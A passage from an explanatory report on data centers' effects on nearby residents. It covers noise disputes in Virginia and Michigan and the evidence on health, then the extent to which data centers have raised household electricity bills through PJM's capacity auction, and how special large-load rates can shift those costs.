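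WTOP's *Cutting through the noise* (2022) reports that the association began receiving complaints in April 2022, including lost sleep and more frequent migraines. Amazon called the matter a priority and started fitting sound-reducing shrouds that September. It then modified the fans, finishing in August 2023, at a cost residents estimate at $30 million. Potomac Local's *Amazon tones down its data center noise after residents sound the alarm* (2023) quotes a Prince William Times report that the work cut the sound by about 10 decibels, roughly halving its loudness.

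Complaints continued. Residents logged readings for eight months after the retrofit, and 82 of 585 daytime readings (14%) and 212 of 412 nighttime readings (51%) exceeded the county's limits, according to a presentation in Prince William County's *AWS Data Center Update* (2024). Those percentages probably overstate how often Amazon broke the rules, because residents may have taken more readings when the noise was worst, and the meter also picked up traffic. But a good deal of low-frequency sound evidently remained, since the residents' dBC averages were still about 60 to 63.

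The county's consultants had trouble separating the data center's noise from other noise in the area. Nelson Acoustical's *Great Oaks Monitoring Update* (2025) lists "Some Exceedances?" and attributes the dBC level only partly to the data center. Some of the highest readings came during a Monday rush hour. The consultants also detected a strong 90 Hz tone that began at about 2:45 a.m. on weekdays, which is unusual for a facility that runs all week.

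A later test did show a violation. According to July 2025 minutes from Prince William County (2025), it had taken a year of testing to get a clear reading of the Amazon site. Great Oak is therefore good evidence that a large data center can exceed a legal noise limit at homes 600 feet away, and that a retrofit can reduce noise substantially without satisfying residents.

### Sites that meet their limits

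The Vantage campus in Sterling, in neighboring Loudoun County, runs on gas turbines that operate continuously on site. The county supervisor's readings of 51 to 53 dBA were below the limit of 55, but residents report a hum and a vibration. The readings and the reports could both be right, because a short dBA reading at a property line can't show whether a low-frequency tone is audible in a bedroom.

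Compass Datacenters had a similar dispute near Leesburg, also in Loudoun County, in 2023. Chan (2023) reported in *Virginia's 'Data Center Alley' residents say an eerie hum is keeping them* that the company's own measurements were below 55 decibels, but the county had received more than 40 complaints. One resident who heard the noise lived more than three miles away. Low-pitched sound can travel that far in the right weather, though nobody appears to have published a measurement from that house.

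The Leesburg noise was also seasonal. The buildings used outside air for cooling, and the fans worked hardest when that air was cool. Residents found the fans quiet above 70°F and loudest at about 50°F, so an inspector who visited only in July could have missed the problem. Compass found that it could cool the buildings with 20% less fan power, but standard engineering formulas suggest this would reduce the noise by only one or two decibels, which few people would notice. Some residents heard the noise return in the fall.

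### Dowagiac, Michigan

WPTV interviewed neighbors of the Dowagiac facility for its August story about Florida. The facility belongs to a subsidiary of Hyperscale Data, a Las Vegas company. It drew about 30 MW and spent years mining Bitcoin, running specialized computers that compete to solve numerical puzzles for a cryptocurrency reward. It was not a hyperscale AI campus, despite the owner's name.

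The Dowagiac data center has operated since March 2022, according to the plaintiffs in *Valenzuela et al v. Alliance Cloud Services, LLC* (2026). Watershed Voice's *Hyperscale Data Inc. finalizes data center campus expansion in Dowagiac* (2026) reported that it stands within 300 feet of a street with more than 30 homes, half the distance between Amazon's buildings and Great Oak. The building had an exposed wall so that outside air could cool the computers. Hyperscale's chief executive, William Horne, confirmed that this cooling system was the main source of the noise, according to ABC57's *Hyperscale CEO hears residents concerns over expanding Dowagiac Data Center*.

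Neighbors told WXYZ, a Detroit television station, that the noise sounded like a vacuum cleaner with a clogged filter and had run around the clock since 2024. Lindy Valenzuela said that on hot days she and her husband got headaches after a few minutes outdoors, and that they could hear the fans from their young son's crib.

ABC57's *Dowagiac City Council denies a petition for a Moratorium* reported that the council turned down the petition and reviewed the city's noise rules instead. In March 2026 the council adopted the city's first decibel limits for industry, set at 65 dBA in residential districts by day and 55 dBA from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Mayor Patrick Bakeman argued that moratoriums are generally for places without rules on an issue, and that Dowagiac now had them.

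Enforcing those rules has been slow. WXYZ, citing the city manager, reported that the city had fined the company, but it gave no amount. The company was also fighting notices of violation in court, according to Watershed Voice's *Hyperscale CEO breaks silence at contentious Dowagiac city council meeting* (2026). Hyperscale Data disputes the city's readings and the method used to take them. On August 10 the council approved $10,000 for a certified sound engineer to help build the city's case, according to Watershed Voice's *Dowagiac council approves $10K for sound study at data center* (2026). No result from that study appears to be public.

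The only publicly reported reading from a home is informal. A meter showed 58 to 63 decibels in a video from a homeowner's porch, according to We Got This Covered's *Multiple residents have sued over the sound emissions*. If the meter was accurate and set to dBA, that level would exceed the night limit but not the day limit.

Horne replied that independent engineers hired by the company had taken readings with the mining equipment off that were still close to the city's limits, which would mean that other sources contribute to the noise. That is possible. Where the background is already 55 dBA, a data center that produces 55 dBA on its own raises the total to only 58. But the company does not seem to have released the readings, and it matters a great deal whether they were close to 55 or 65 dBA.

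Valenzuela and another resident, John Valdes, sued on May 26 for nuisance and negligence. They want to represent everyone who has lived within a mile of the site during the period the law allows. The case concerns property damage, including lower home values, but not environmental harm, according to Watershed Voice's *Dowagiac residents hear update on class-action lawsuit against Hyperscale Data Inc* (2026). The factual allegations include neighbors' accounts but no sound readings from their homes. Laura Sheets, the plaintiffs' lawyer, told WXYZ that in most states a company can be liable for a nuisance even if it violates no local ordinance.

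At a public meeting in July, Horne promised to end the mining within three months, seal the exposed wall and put up a permanent barrier on the side facing the homes. The company also offered to buy neighbors' houses at market value and pay their moving costs. Residents were unimpressed, and one on the nearest street said he would want more than three times his home's value.

Bitcoin mining at the Dowagiac data center stopped on September 1, and residents noticed the difference. "I can hear the birds now too, it's insane," Ami File says in ABC57's *Bitcoin mining ceases at Dowagiac data center, consistent humming no longer heard*. The sudden quiet is better evidence that the mining caused the noise than any of the disputed decibel readings, although measurements from before and after the shutdown would have been stronger.

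The quiet may be temporary. Hyperscale Data (2026) announced that it was preparing the building for a 20 MW AI customer with an option on another 32 MW, and that it eventually hopes to have about 340 MW at the site. Horne could not say how loud the AI operation would be. The company is also considering selling or leasing the property.

Dowagiac shows that a 30 MW building with an open wall can make life unpleasant for people 300 feet away, but it is a poor guide to the noise of a new AI campus. Bitcoin miners typically use thousands of small, fast fans in simple, well-ventilated buildings, whereas much of the noise from a liquid-cooled AI campus would come from large outdoor fans. The campus would also have far more heat to remove. If the noise per megawatt stayed the same, an increase from 30 to 340 MW would add 10 to 11 decibels and make the site sound about twice as loud.

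Other Bitcoin mines have drawn similar complaints. A school in Michigan's Upper Peninsula obtained a temporary restraining order to shut one down, according to Inside Climate News' *A Bitcoin Mine Came to Michigan’s Upper Peninsula*. Neighbors suing a mine in Granbury, Texas, allege migraines, ringing ears and dizziness, according to *Granbury Residents Demand Answers from MARA’s Bitcoin Mine*, published by Earthjustice on behalf of the plaintiffs.

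Microsoft's new AI data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, is a closer comparison for the campuses that towns were debating in August. Residents have sued over noise, light and dust (Cawley, 2026, *The 'world's most powerful AI data center' hit with massive class-action lawsuit*). They describe a low-level hum that is hard to measure and say it is lowering property values (Freedman, 2026, *Data center noise lawsuits test limits of local ordinances*). These are allegations, but they suggest that a modern design doesn't prevent complaints.

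### Does the noise damage health?

The best evidence on noise and health comes from studies of roads, railways and aircraft. These studies have established how annoyance and disturbed sleep increase with the sound level, and provide the strongest evidence linking noise to heart disease. The World Health Organization recommends keeping average road traffic noise at night below 45 dBA.

In a 1974 guideline, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommended a day-night average of no more than 55 decibels outdoors. This average adds 10 decibels to nighttime sound because people are trying to sleep, so a machine running day and night at a steady 49 dBA reaches 55. Residents' readings at Great Oak would correspond to a day-night average of about 64 to 71 before the retrofit and 54 to 61 afterward. This comparison is rough because the meters were not precision instruments and the readings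 included other sounds. The EPA also included a margin of safety and did not intend the guideline as a legal standard, as a developer's consultants pointed out in Justified DataPower's *Raylan Data Center Noise Summary Report* (2026).

Research on low-frequency noise in general is less conclusive. A systematic review of observational studies found consistent links with annoyance, but weaker evidence of effects on sleep and other outcomes. Laboratory and field studies suggest that deep or tonal sound can annoy people and affect their sleep at dBA levels that seem harmless.

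Nobody appears to have published a peer-reviewed study comparing measured noise from data centers with the health of people living nearby. Bray and Dominici hypothesize that the noise could cause harm because it is continuous, tonal, low-pitched and present at night, all features linked to problems in earlier research. Rick Neitzel, a professor of environmental health at the University of Michigan, told WXYZ that community noise "at high enough levels" is associated with high blood pressure, heart attacks, stroke and depression. It is still unknown whether data center noise reaches those levels at many homes.

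Neighbors' reports of headaches and poor sleep deserve weight, especially where many people describe the same symptoms, but they can't establish on their own that noise is the cause. People near a data center may also breathe generator exhaust or live beside a highway, and those who feel unfairly treated by a company or council tend to find the same sound more annoying. A good study would have to measure these factors too.

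Noise from the loudest sites probably disturbs neighbours' sleep and seriously annoys them, given the levels at Great Oak and research on traffic noise. The evidence that data center noise causes heart disease or other chronic illness is much weaker. Even *Is data center noise a health hazard?*, from the campaign group Quiet Communities, answers its title question with "It can be."

### The viral claims about 96 decibels and infrasound

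Social media posts in 2026 claimed that AI data centers expose nearby homes to 96 decibels around the clock. The city of Linn Valley, Kansas, checked this and related claims for its residents in *Data Center Noise and Infrasound*, last reviewed on July 29. It called the 96-decibel claim misleading because levels that high occur beside individual machines or inside equipment rooms.

The way sound weakens with distance supports the city. A machine that produced 96 dBA at 10 feet would produce about 60 dBA at 600 feet in open air. That could still exceed a night-time limit, but 96 dBA carries about 4,000 times as much sound energy. A level of 96 dBA would also be a workplace hazard. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommends no more than 85 dBA over an eight-hour shift and halves the recommended exposure time for every 3 decibels above that, so a worker would reach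 the daily limit in under 40 minutes.

Posts also claim that data centers sicken people with infrasound that official meters cannot detect, but no study has traced these illnesses to data centers. Infrasound is sound below about 20 Hz, near or beneath the lower limit of human hearing. Ordinary dBA meters do largely miss it, but investigators can measure it with suitable instruments. The tones recorded near data centers are mostly at 70 to 140 Hz, well within the audible range.

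### What limits, distance and quieter cooling can do

How useful a noise limit is depends on its level and the scale it uses. A data center running steadily at Dowagiac's night limit of 55 dBA would have a day-night average of 61, well above the EPA guideline of 55. The City of Linn Valley's draft ordinance would allow 55 dBA by day and 45 at night at the nearest home. A data center running steadily at those limits would have a day-night average of 55.

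Some governments are adding rules for deep or tonal sound. Prince William County has been working on limits in dBC and for separate frequency bands. In June, acoustic engineer Sevener (2026) briefed the city of Wixom, Michigan, on a proposed data center ordinance, including how to apply a test for tones. Such rules address the complaints better than dBA limits alone, but they require better equipment and trained staff.

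Strict limits can be hard to enforce. In Prince William County, background noise in many areas is already at or near the lower limits residents want, and an official warned that this would make violations difficult to prove in court. Potomac Local's *Data center noise still shakes homes in Great Oak* (2025) reported that residents had lost patience by June 2025, when the county delayed its new ordinance again. The county also said it had no legal authority to make developers model their noise or test it at the property line, according to its June 2025 minutes (Prince William County, 2025). Gaining that authority would require a change in state law.

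Bray and Dominici estimate that noise predictions made before construction could be off by 5 to 8 decibels at a nearby home, even with a standard method. A forecast of 53 dBA therefore gives little assurance that a site will meet a 55 dBA limit. They propose measuring for at least 72 hours, and preferably a week, with simultaneous readings inside and outside homes and at a control location away from the data center.

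Distance reduces noise, but each further reduction takes more land. Linn Valley's draft would require 500 feet between homes and most data centers, and 1,000 feet for large ones. Doubling the distance this way lowers the sound by about 6 decibels, though the gain may be smaller beside a campus whose fans are spread over a wide area. The nearest homes to Project Tango in Palm Beach County would have been about 1,150 feet away, nearly twice as far as at Great Oak. But the project's 600 MW was about three times the capacity of Amazon's substation at Great Oak, and tripling the same equipment would add back about 5 decibels.

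Some developers put distance between their data centers and the neighbors by buying the nearest houses. In Vineland, New Jersey, the head of a data center company said it had bought the closest homes for employees, according to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The company insists that noise will not be a problem once the site is complete.

Developers can reduce cooling noise at its source by using more fans at lower speeds. A fan running at half speed moves half as much air but is about 15 decibels quieter. Two such fans can replace one at full speed and still be 12 decibels quieter, if the cooling coils are large enough to work with slower air. The developer pays for the extra equipment and space. Evaporative cooling can also reduce the amount of air that fans must move, but it uses more water.

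Liquid cooling removes many or all of the small fans inside the servers, which mainly benefits people working in the building. The noise that reaches neighbors depends more on the outdoor equipment. Bray and Dominici estimate from ratings of individual machines that the noisiest air-cooled arrangements emit 15 to 30 decibels more than designs that mostly avoid large fans. The difference at a neighbor's house could be much smaller, and nobody has yet compared operating data centers that differ mainly in their cooling.

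## Have data centers raised household electricity bills?

Data centers have raised household bills in much of the territory of PJM, which runs the power grid and wholesale electricity market in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. They probably add about $10 a month there for a household that bears the full wholesale cost. There is much less evidence of an increase elsewhere. From 2019 to 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster.

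### What a household pays for

A household electricity bill covers the cost of generating power, moving it over high-voltage transmission lines and delivering it through local distribution wires. It also includes other charges, such as taxes, efficiency programs and storm repairs. Generation is usually the largest part. In PJM, it includes both energy, which is the electricity itself, and capacity, which is a payment to power plants for being available when demand peaks.

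A new data center can push most of these charges in either direction.

| Part of the bill | How a data center can raise it | How a data center can lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | More expensive plants run more often | New, cheaper plants built for it also serve other customers |
| Capacity | Supply gets tighter and the price of all capacity rises | It helps pay for plants that would otherwise sit idle |
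| Transmission | The utility builds new lines and substations | It shares the cost of existing lines |
| Distribution | Usually little effect, since large sites connect to transmission lines | Usually little effect, for the same reason |
| Other charges | The utility writes off equipment if the project fails | It pays taxes and program fees |

The savings come from spreading fixed costs over more sales. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on plants and wires and sells 10 million megawatt-hours. It has to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover that spending. A data center with a steady load of 100 MW buys another 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. If the utility has capacity to spare and builds nothing new, it can cut the charge to 9.2 cents for everyone.

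If serving the data center adds $87.6 million a year to the utility's costs, that saving disappears, and any further cost makes other customers worse off. Large customers typically pay less per kilowatt-hour than households, so in practice the break-even point is lower.

### How PJM's capacity auction works

PJM buys capacity in an auction, normally three years ahead. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), written for New Jersey's utility regulator, describes the process.

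PJM starts by forecasting peak demand for a "delivery year", which runs from June through May. Utilities report the data centers they expect, and PJM bases most of its forecast of data center load on those reports. It then calculates how much capacity would keep shortages to about one day in ten years, and draws a demand curve around that amount.

Power plant owners submit offers, and PJM accepts the cheapest ones until supply meets the demand curve. Every accepted plant in an area receives the same price, however low its own offer was. The companies that supply retail customers then pay PJM for their share of the capacity and pass the cost on to those customers.

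The demand curve is steep. Under its standard design, the price is at its maximum when supply is 99% of the requirement, falls to half that at 101.5%, and reaches zero at 106%. The requirement for the latest auction was about 156,000 MW, so a change of only 3,900 MW could double or halve the price. The forecast used for that auction included 21,470 MW of data centers.

Because one price applies to all capacity, a small shortage can raise total payments sharply. An old 1,000 MW nuclear plant that earned about $29,000 a day at one year's price would earn $270,000 a day at the next year's price without producing any more electricity. Lahvis and colleagues cite an estimate that data centers raised total payments in the 2026/27 auction by 82% but increased the amount of capacity bought by only 0.7%.

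### Auction results since 2024/25

According to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), the capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day in 2024/25 to $269.92 in 2025/26, and has been above $320 in each of the three auctions since.

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimated the data center share by simulating each auction without existing or forecast data centers and comparing the totals. The first three estimates below come from its *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), and the latest comes from its *Market Monitor Report* (2026).

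| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Auction total | Amount due to data centers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | No estimate | – |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 64% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |

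Over the last four auctions, data centers account for $29.4 billion, or 46% of the total.

A temporary price cap reduced their share even though the data center load in PJM's forecasts nearly tripled. The cap came out of an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, according to Utility Dive, a trade publication. Prices reached the cap in each of the last three auctions. The monitor estimates that without it, data centers would have raised the 2027/28 total by 283% instead of 66%. PJM simulated the latest auction without the cap and got a price of $554.72 in most of the region and a total of $29.7 billion.

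Capacity would have become more expensive even without data centers. Subtracting the costs the monitor attributes to them leaves $5.4 billion for 2025/26 and about $10 billion for 2028/29, compared with $2.2 billion for 2024/25. Part of the 2025/26 increase came from rule changes. PJM began counting less of many power plants' capacity as dependable, and the Virginia territory of the utility Dominion Energy joined the auction after several years outside it.

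### What the increase costs a household

Suppose a household uses 2 kilowatts (0.002 megawatts) when the region's demand peaks. Capacity for that household costs about 6 cents a day at $28.92 per megawatt-day and 54 cents a day at $269.92. If the supplier passes on the whole increase, the household pays 48 cents more a day, or about $14.50 more in a 30-day month.

Data centers caused only part of that. If the 64% of the auction total that the monitor attributed to them also applies to the price, they account for about $10 of the household's $16 monthly capacity charge in 2025/26. At the 45% share for 2026/27, they account for about $9 of nearly $20.

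The monitor has also put data centers' share of the total wholesale price at $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or 9%, from January through July 2026, Utility Dive (2026) reported. That is about $9.40 a month for a home that uses 900 kilowatt-hours. The two figures agree, but they don't independently confirm each other because both rest on the monitor's simulations.

How much of this reaches household bills varies by location. According to PJM (2026), customers will pay less than the $16.4 billion auction total because some suppliers own power plants or have contracts at other prices. A utility that owns plants pays the auction price for its customers but also receives that price for its plants, so the payments and earnings largely cancel out if regulators credit the earnings to customers.

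New Jersey's utilities gave up that arrangement, and Lahvis and colleagues describe the state's customers as "directly and fully exposed" to PJM's markets. Average electricity bills there rose by roughly 17% to 20% in 2025, partly because of capacity prices. The state's capacity price rose from $53.60 per megawatt-day in 2024/25 to $269.92, a slightly smaller increase than the regional one because New Jersey started from a higher price. For the same 2-kilowatt household, the increase comes to about $13 a month.

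### Paying for data centers that have not been built

Most of the extra capacity cost came from forecast demand. Of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centers in the 2027/28 auction, about $6.2 billion was for facilities that did not yet exist but might be running by the start of the delivery year, according to Utility Dive. Over three auctions, expected growth beyond existing data centers accounted for $21.3 billion.

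Households can therefore pay more because of a data center that opens late or never opens. PJM holds smaller auctions closer to the delivery year to adjust for changes in the forecast, but these don't reset the price from the main auction. The monitor calls the effect of data centers on capacity costs irreversible through May 2028.

These forecasts are hard to get right because developers may approach several utilities about one project, and local opposition may stop it. PJM has tightened its rules and now counts a large new load as firm only if it is at least 50 MW and the customer has made a financial commitment and has, for example, an agreement for electric service. PJM has also hired a consulting firm to prepare an independent forecast.

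In November 2026, state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor urged PJM to go further by postponing its December auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

The monitor's estimate also has a weakness, because its simulation removes data centers from demand but keeps the same power plants and offers. Without the boom, owners would probably have closed more old plants, and the price would have fallen less than in the simulation. This matters less for the first large increase, in 2025/26, which owners had little warning of, than for later years, when high prices gave them a good reason to keep plants open.

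### Is the auction itself to blame?

Some analysts blame PJM's rules more than its new customers. SemiAnalysis reconstructed the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy. *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that errors in the model cost the region's residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis sells its reconstruction and other energy data to clients, and it published part of its method only for subscribers, which makes the figure harder to check.

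*The capacity market crisis is a design problem* (Greene and Willey, 2026) argues that PJM came to depend too much on short-term prices. If utilities had bought most of their capacity years earlier under long contracts, a sudden shortage would have raised the price of only the rest.

These arguments are compatible with the monitor's. When supply is tight and the demand curve is steep, either removing 10,000 MW of data centers or correcting a modeling error of a few thousand megawatts could alone lower the price sharply. The estimated effects of the two changes may add up to more than the whole increase, so subtracting SemiAnalysis's $12 billion from the monitor's total is not a valid way to find the data center share.

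PJM itself accepts that data centers are the main new pressure on costs. According to Lahvis and colleagues, PJM wrote in May 2026 that rapid data center growth and the slow response of supply would have raised costs significantly even if every rule had worked perfectly.

High prices are supposed to solve the problem by attracting new power plants, but so far they have attracted few. The latest auction secured only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades to existing ones. In July 2025, PJM (2025) said developers had approval for more than 46,000 MW that they had not yet built, and many were struggling with permits, equipment shortages and changing costs. Meanwhile, most of the extra money goes to the owners of existing plants.

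### Energy and transmission costs

Capacity is only part of the wholesale price. In the first half of 2026, wholesale power in PJM cost an average of $114.50 per megawatt-hour, up from $76.16 a year earlier. Energy accounted for more than $23 of that increase and capacity for about $13.

January had a large effect on that average. Energy alone cost $155 per megawatt-hour that month, about three times as much as in June, and January accounted for a third of wholesale spending over the six months.

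The average energy price in PJM rose by half in 2025, from $33.74 to $50.73 per megawatt-hour, and the monitor attributed 58.5% of the increase to fuel and other consumables. Average demand grew by 3.7% that year. Data centers probably raised energy prices somewhat, because grid operators meet extra demand by running more expensive plants.

Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that data centers have also raised energy and transmission costs. The monitor's figure of $10.48 per megawatt-hour excludes those increases, so the total for PJM could be higher. However, a large part of the recent increase in energy prices would have happened without data centers.

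Transmission costs rose only 5.6% between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. But utilities recover the cost of a new line over decades, so projects they have already started will affect bills for a long time.

In *Connection Costs* (2025), the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, examined utilities' plans for lines and substations that connect individual data centers to the grid in seven PJM states. It found about $4.3 billion of these projects from 2024 that utilities would charge to customers in general instead of billing the data centers directly.

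That figure is the cost of construction, not the annual increase in bills. If customers repay an eighth of it each year, including financing costs and the utilities' profit, the charge would be about $540 million a year. That would add around 3% to PJM's transmission costs, which are currently about $16 billion a year. Data centers would pay part of the charge, because they are transmission customers too. One year's projects therefore have a small effect, but it would grow if utilities added billions of dollars' worth every year.

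### States where demand grew and prices did not

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, and Brattle, a consulting firm, reached a more favorable conclusion in a 2025 study of retail prices. They compared the change in each state's average electricity price from 2019 to 2024, after inflation, with changes in demand and other possible causes, including natural gas prices, wildfires, rooftop solar and state renewable power requirements. They used regression, a statistical method that estimates how closely each factor is associated with price changes while holding the others constant.

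States with faster growth in demand tended to have smaller price increases, or decreases. In North Dakota, demand rose by almost 40%, partly because of data centers, and the average price fell by about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour after inflation. In Virginia, which has the country's largest concentration of data centers, demand rose by 14% and the average price fell by about a cent. California's demand fell slightly, while its price rose by more than 6 cents.

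Spreading fixed costs over more sales is a plausible explanation, especially in places with spare power plants and lines. National demand grew by only 0.1% a year from 2005 to 2019, as Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid note, so many utilities had room for new customers. Growth then rose to 1.7% a year from 2020 to 2025.

The results don't prove that new demand lowered prices, though. Companies that use a lot of electricity look for places where it is cheap and likely to stay cheap, so low prices may have attracted the demand. The study also counted growth in demand from every source, including factories, oil fields and new residents.

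An average price across all customers can also hide what happens to households. Suppose homes pay 16 cents per kilowatt-hour and data centers pay 8. If data centers grow from a tenth of electricity sales to a quarter, the average price falls from 15.2 cents to 14, even though homes still pay 16.

Timing explains most of the apparent conflict with the PJM figures. The study ended in 2024, and the capacity price of $269.92 per megawatt-day took effect on June 1, 2025. During the study period, customers were paying prices from earlier auctions, in which PJM had bought more than enough capacity. The regional price varied but never exceeded $165, and by 2024/25 it was $28.92. A new data center could help pay for the existing system while there was surplus capacity, but it would raise the price of capacity for everyone once the surplus was gone.

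The difference also depends on how a state sets prices. Where regulators set rates to cover a utility's total costs, an expensive new plant raises the average rate only slightly. In PJM, a shortage raises the price paid for all capacity, old and new.

### Virginia's audit and what followed

Virginia's legislature asked its auditors, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), to examine data centers. Their December 2024 report, *Data Centers in Virginia*, found that data centers were paying their full share of the cost of service under the rates then in force, and that households were not subsidizing them.

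JLARC expected this to change because the state would need many new power plants and transmission lines if data centers kept growing, and other customers would pay some of the cost. Its consultants projected that a typical household served by Dominion Energy could pay an extra $14 to $37 a month by 2040, not counting inflation.

The first part of JLARC's conclusion is good evidence for the period it covers, since the auditors had access to detailed utility costs. But it doesn't establish whether data centers raised bills, because a data center can pay the same capacity price as other customers, and so receive no subsidy, while its demand raises that price for everyone.

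The audit also came out before the higher capacity prices took effect. In the 2025/26 auction, the price in Dominion's territory was about $444 per megawatt-day, well above the regional price, because demand there was high compared with local supply and the amount of power that lines could bring into the area. Dominion's power plants earned the higher price too, which offset much of the cost for its customers.

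In November 2025 Virginia's utility regulator created a separate rate class for customers that use 25 MW or more, partly to protect households from the costs JLARC had forecast. The new rates begin in 2027, so it is too early to judge them by actual bills.

### What else has raised bills

Electricity prices were rising before the AI boom. The national average price rose 21% from November 2020 to November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to Heatmap's *Americans Now Blame Data Centers for Their Rising Power Bills*. Natural gas, the country's largest source of electricity, became much more expensive over those two years, particularly after Russia invaded Ukraine. General inflation also pushed up wages and equipment prices.

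Utilities have also been replacing old poles, wires and transformers, which tends to raise the distribution part of a bill. Much of this work would be necessary even without new data centers. In the West, utilities are spending heavily on wildfire insurance and on burying power lines. On the Gulf and Atlantic coasts, they charge customers for repairing hurricane damage and strengthening the grid against future storms.

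These causes make it hard to learn much by comparing bills near data centers with bills elsewhere. Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* gives the example of Aurora, Illinois, where residents complained about electricity bills before the city adopted a moratorium. More than 1.5 gigawatts of data centers operate in the surrounding county, and residential rates there were at a three-year high. But northern Illinois is part of PJM, so its residents would have paid much of the increase even if those data centers had been in Ohio or New Jersey.

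The data center industry says it is not solely responsible for higher rates in the places where it builds. It is right about the country as a whole, because data centers used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, too little to explain most of a national rate increase that had begun years earlier. Its argument is weaker in PJM, where a few percent of extra demand can multiply the capacity price.

In March 2026, major technology companies pledged at the White House to protect other customers from these costs. Bowring believes they cannot keep that promise under PJM's current rules, because a single auction sets the price for both data centers and households.

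### Forecasts to 2030

Forecasts of how much data centers will add to wholesale electricity costs by 2030 range from 6% to 29%. The Open Energy Outlook, a project of Carnegie Mellon and North Carolina State universities, estimated in 2025 that data centers and cryptocurrency mining would raise generation costs by 8% on average across the US and by more than 25% in central and northern Virginia.

An increase in wholesale costs would raise a household's bill by a smaller percentage. If wholesale costs make up half of a $150 monthly bill, a 6% to 29% increase in those costs would add about $4.50 to $22. The effect could take years to reach customers whose utilities have long contracts.

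The range is wide largely because nobody knows how many data centers companies will build. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid cite scenarios from EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, in which data centers' peak demand rises from 21 or 22 gigawatts in 2024 to 45, 71 or 94 gigawatts by 2030. The cost of gas, the supply of turbines and the speed of permitting add uncertainty. These forecasts are useful for planning, but they don't show that data centers have already raised anyone's bill.

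The next few years are easier to predict in PJM because auctions have already set the main capacity price, at $333 per megawatt-day or less through May 2028 and $325 for the following year. A household with a 2-kilowatt share of peak demand will pay about $20 a month for capacity if its supplier passes on the full price. PJM has extended the price cap to the auction for 2029/30. If a later auction had no cap and cleared at the $554.72 that PJM simulated, the same household would pay about $33 a month.

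### What applies in Florida

Florida is outside PJM and has no capacity auction. Florida Power & Light, which serves Palm Beach County, owns most of the power plants it relies on, and the state's Public Service Commission sets its rates. The company needs the commission's approval to recover the cost of a new plant or line. A forecast of more data centers can't suddenly raise what customers pay for all its existing plants, the way it can in PJM.

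Bills could still rise. If a utility builds a gas plant to serve data centers and their payments don't cover its cost, regulators may let the utility recover the difference from other customers. Florida also depends heavily on natural gas, and utilities pass their fuel costs on to customers. If data centers elsewhere increase demand for gas and raise its price, Floridians could pay more even without any large data centers in the state.

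The risk is more direct in Lakeland, because its city-owned utility has no outside shareholders to absorb a loss. Suppose new equipment for a 50 MW data center cost $5 million a year to finance and maintain. If the data center ran at full load all year, it could cover this by paying 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on top of the cost of its power. If it used half as much electricity as planned, it would have to pay 2.3 cents, or residents would make up the difference.

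If a data center paid more than it cost to serve, Lakeland could use the surplus to hold down residents' rates. The effect on rates depends mostly on the contract, including whether the data center must pay for power it reserved but didn't use.

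## Can special electricity rates keep the cost off households?

Special rates can keep most of the cost of local power lines and substations off households. In Oregon, they cut a typical household's bill by $1.91 a month in July 2026. But they can't stop a data center from raising the price of capacity across a region such as PJM's. Most are also too new to show what would happen if a large customer failed.

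### How regulators divide a utility's costs

To set rates, a state commission first decides how much money a utility may collect in a year, including a profit on what it has built. It then divides that total among classes of customer, such as households, small businesses and factories. Commissions usually split billing costs according to the number of customers in each class, fuel costs according to how much electricity each class uses, and the cost of power plants and transmission lines according to each class's share of peak demand.

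Dividing costs among customers by their share of peak demand can raise household bills when a new customer is expensive to serve. Suppose plants and lines cost a utility $100 million a year and households account for 500 MW of a 1,000 MW peak, so they pay $50 million. A 250 MW data center arrives, and the utility builds new plants that cost another $50 million a year. Households' share of the peak falls to 40%, but the total cost is now $150 million, so they pay $60 million. They pay $10 million more without using any more power, while the data center pays $30 million of the $50 million it added.

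If the new plants cost only $20 million a year, households would pay $48 million and be better off. So new demand doesn't have to raise existing customers' rates. Meyer, Kershaw and colleagues (2026) also argue this in *Federal Transmission Pricing Volume 2*. A commission can remove the risk of an increase by charging the data center directly for whatever the utility builds to serve it, but this is hard when a new plant or line serves many customers.

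### What a large-load tariff does

A large-load tariff is a separate set of electricity rates and contract terms for very large customers. Its main protection is usually a minimum payment that covers most of the power the customer reserved, even if it uses less. Under a long contract, those payments continue while the utility pays off its equipment, and a customer that leaves early owes an exit fee. Many tariffs also require collateral, meaning cash or a guarantee that the utility can claim if the customer stops paying. The customer may also have to pay for its own connection.

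Suppose a utility builds an $80 million substation for a 200 MW data center and needs $10 million a year to pay for it. The data center's payments would cover this if it used all the power it reserved. If it used less, the utility would ask its regulator for permission to collect the shortfall from other customers.

| What the data center does | Shortfall with no minimum payment | Shortfall with an 85% minimum from the planned opening date |
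|---|---|---|
| Uses all the power it reserved | None | None |
| Uses half of it | $5 million a year | $1.5 million a year |
| Opens two years late | $20 million in total | $3 million in total |
| Never opens | $10 million a year | $1.5 million a year, while the company keeps paying |

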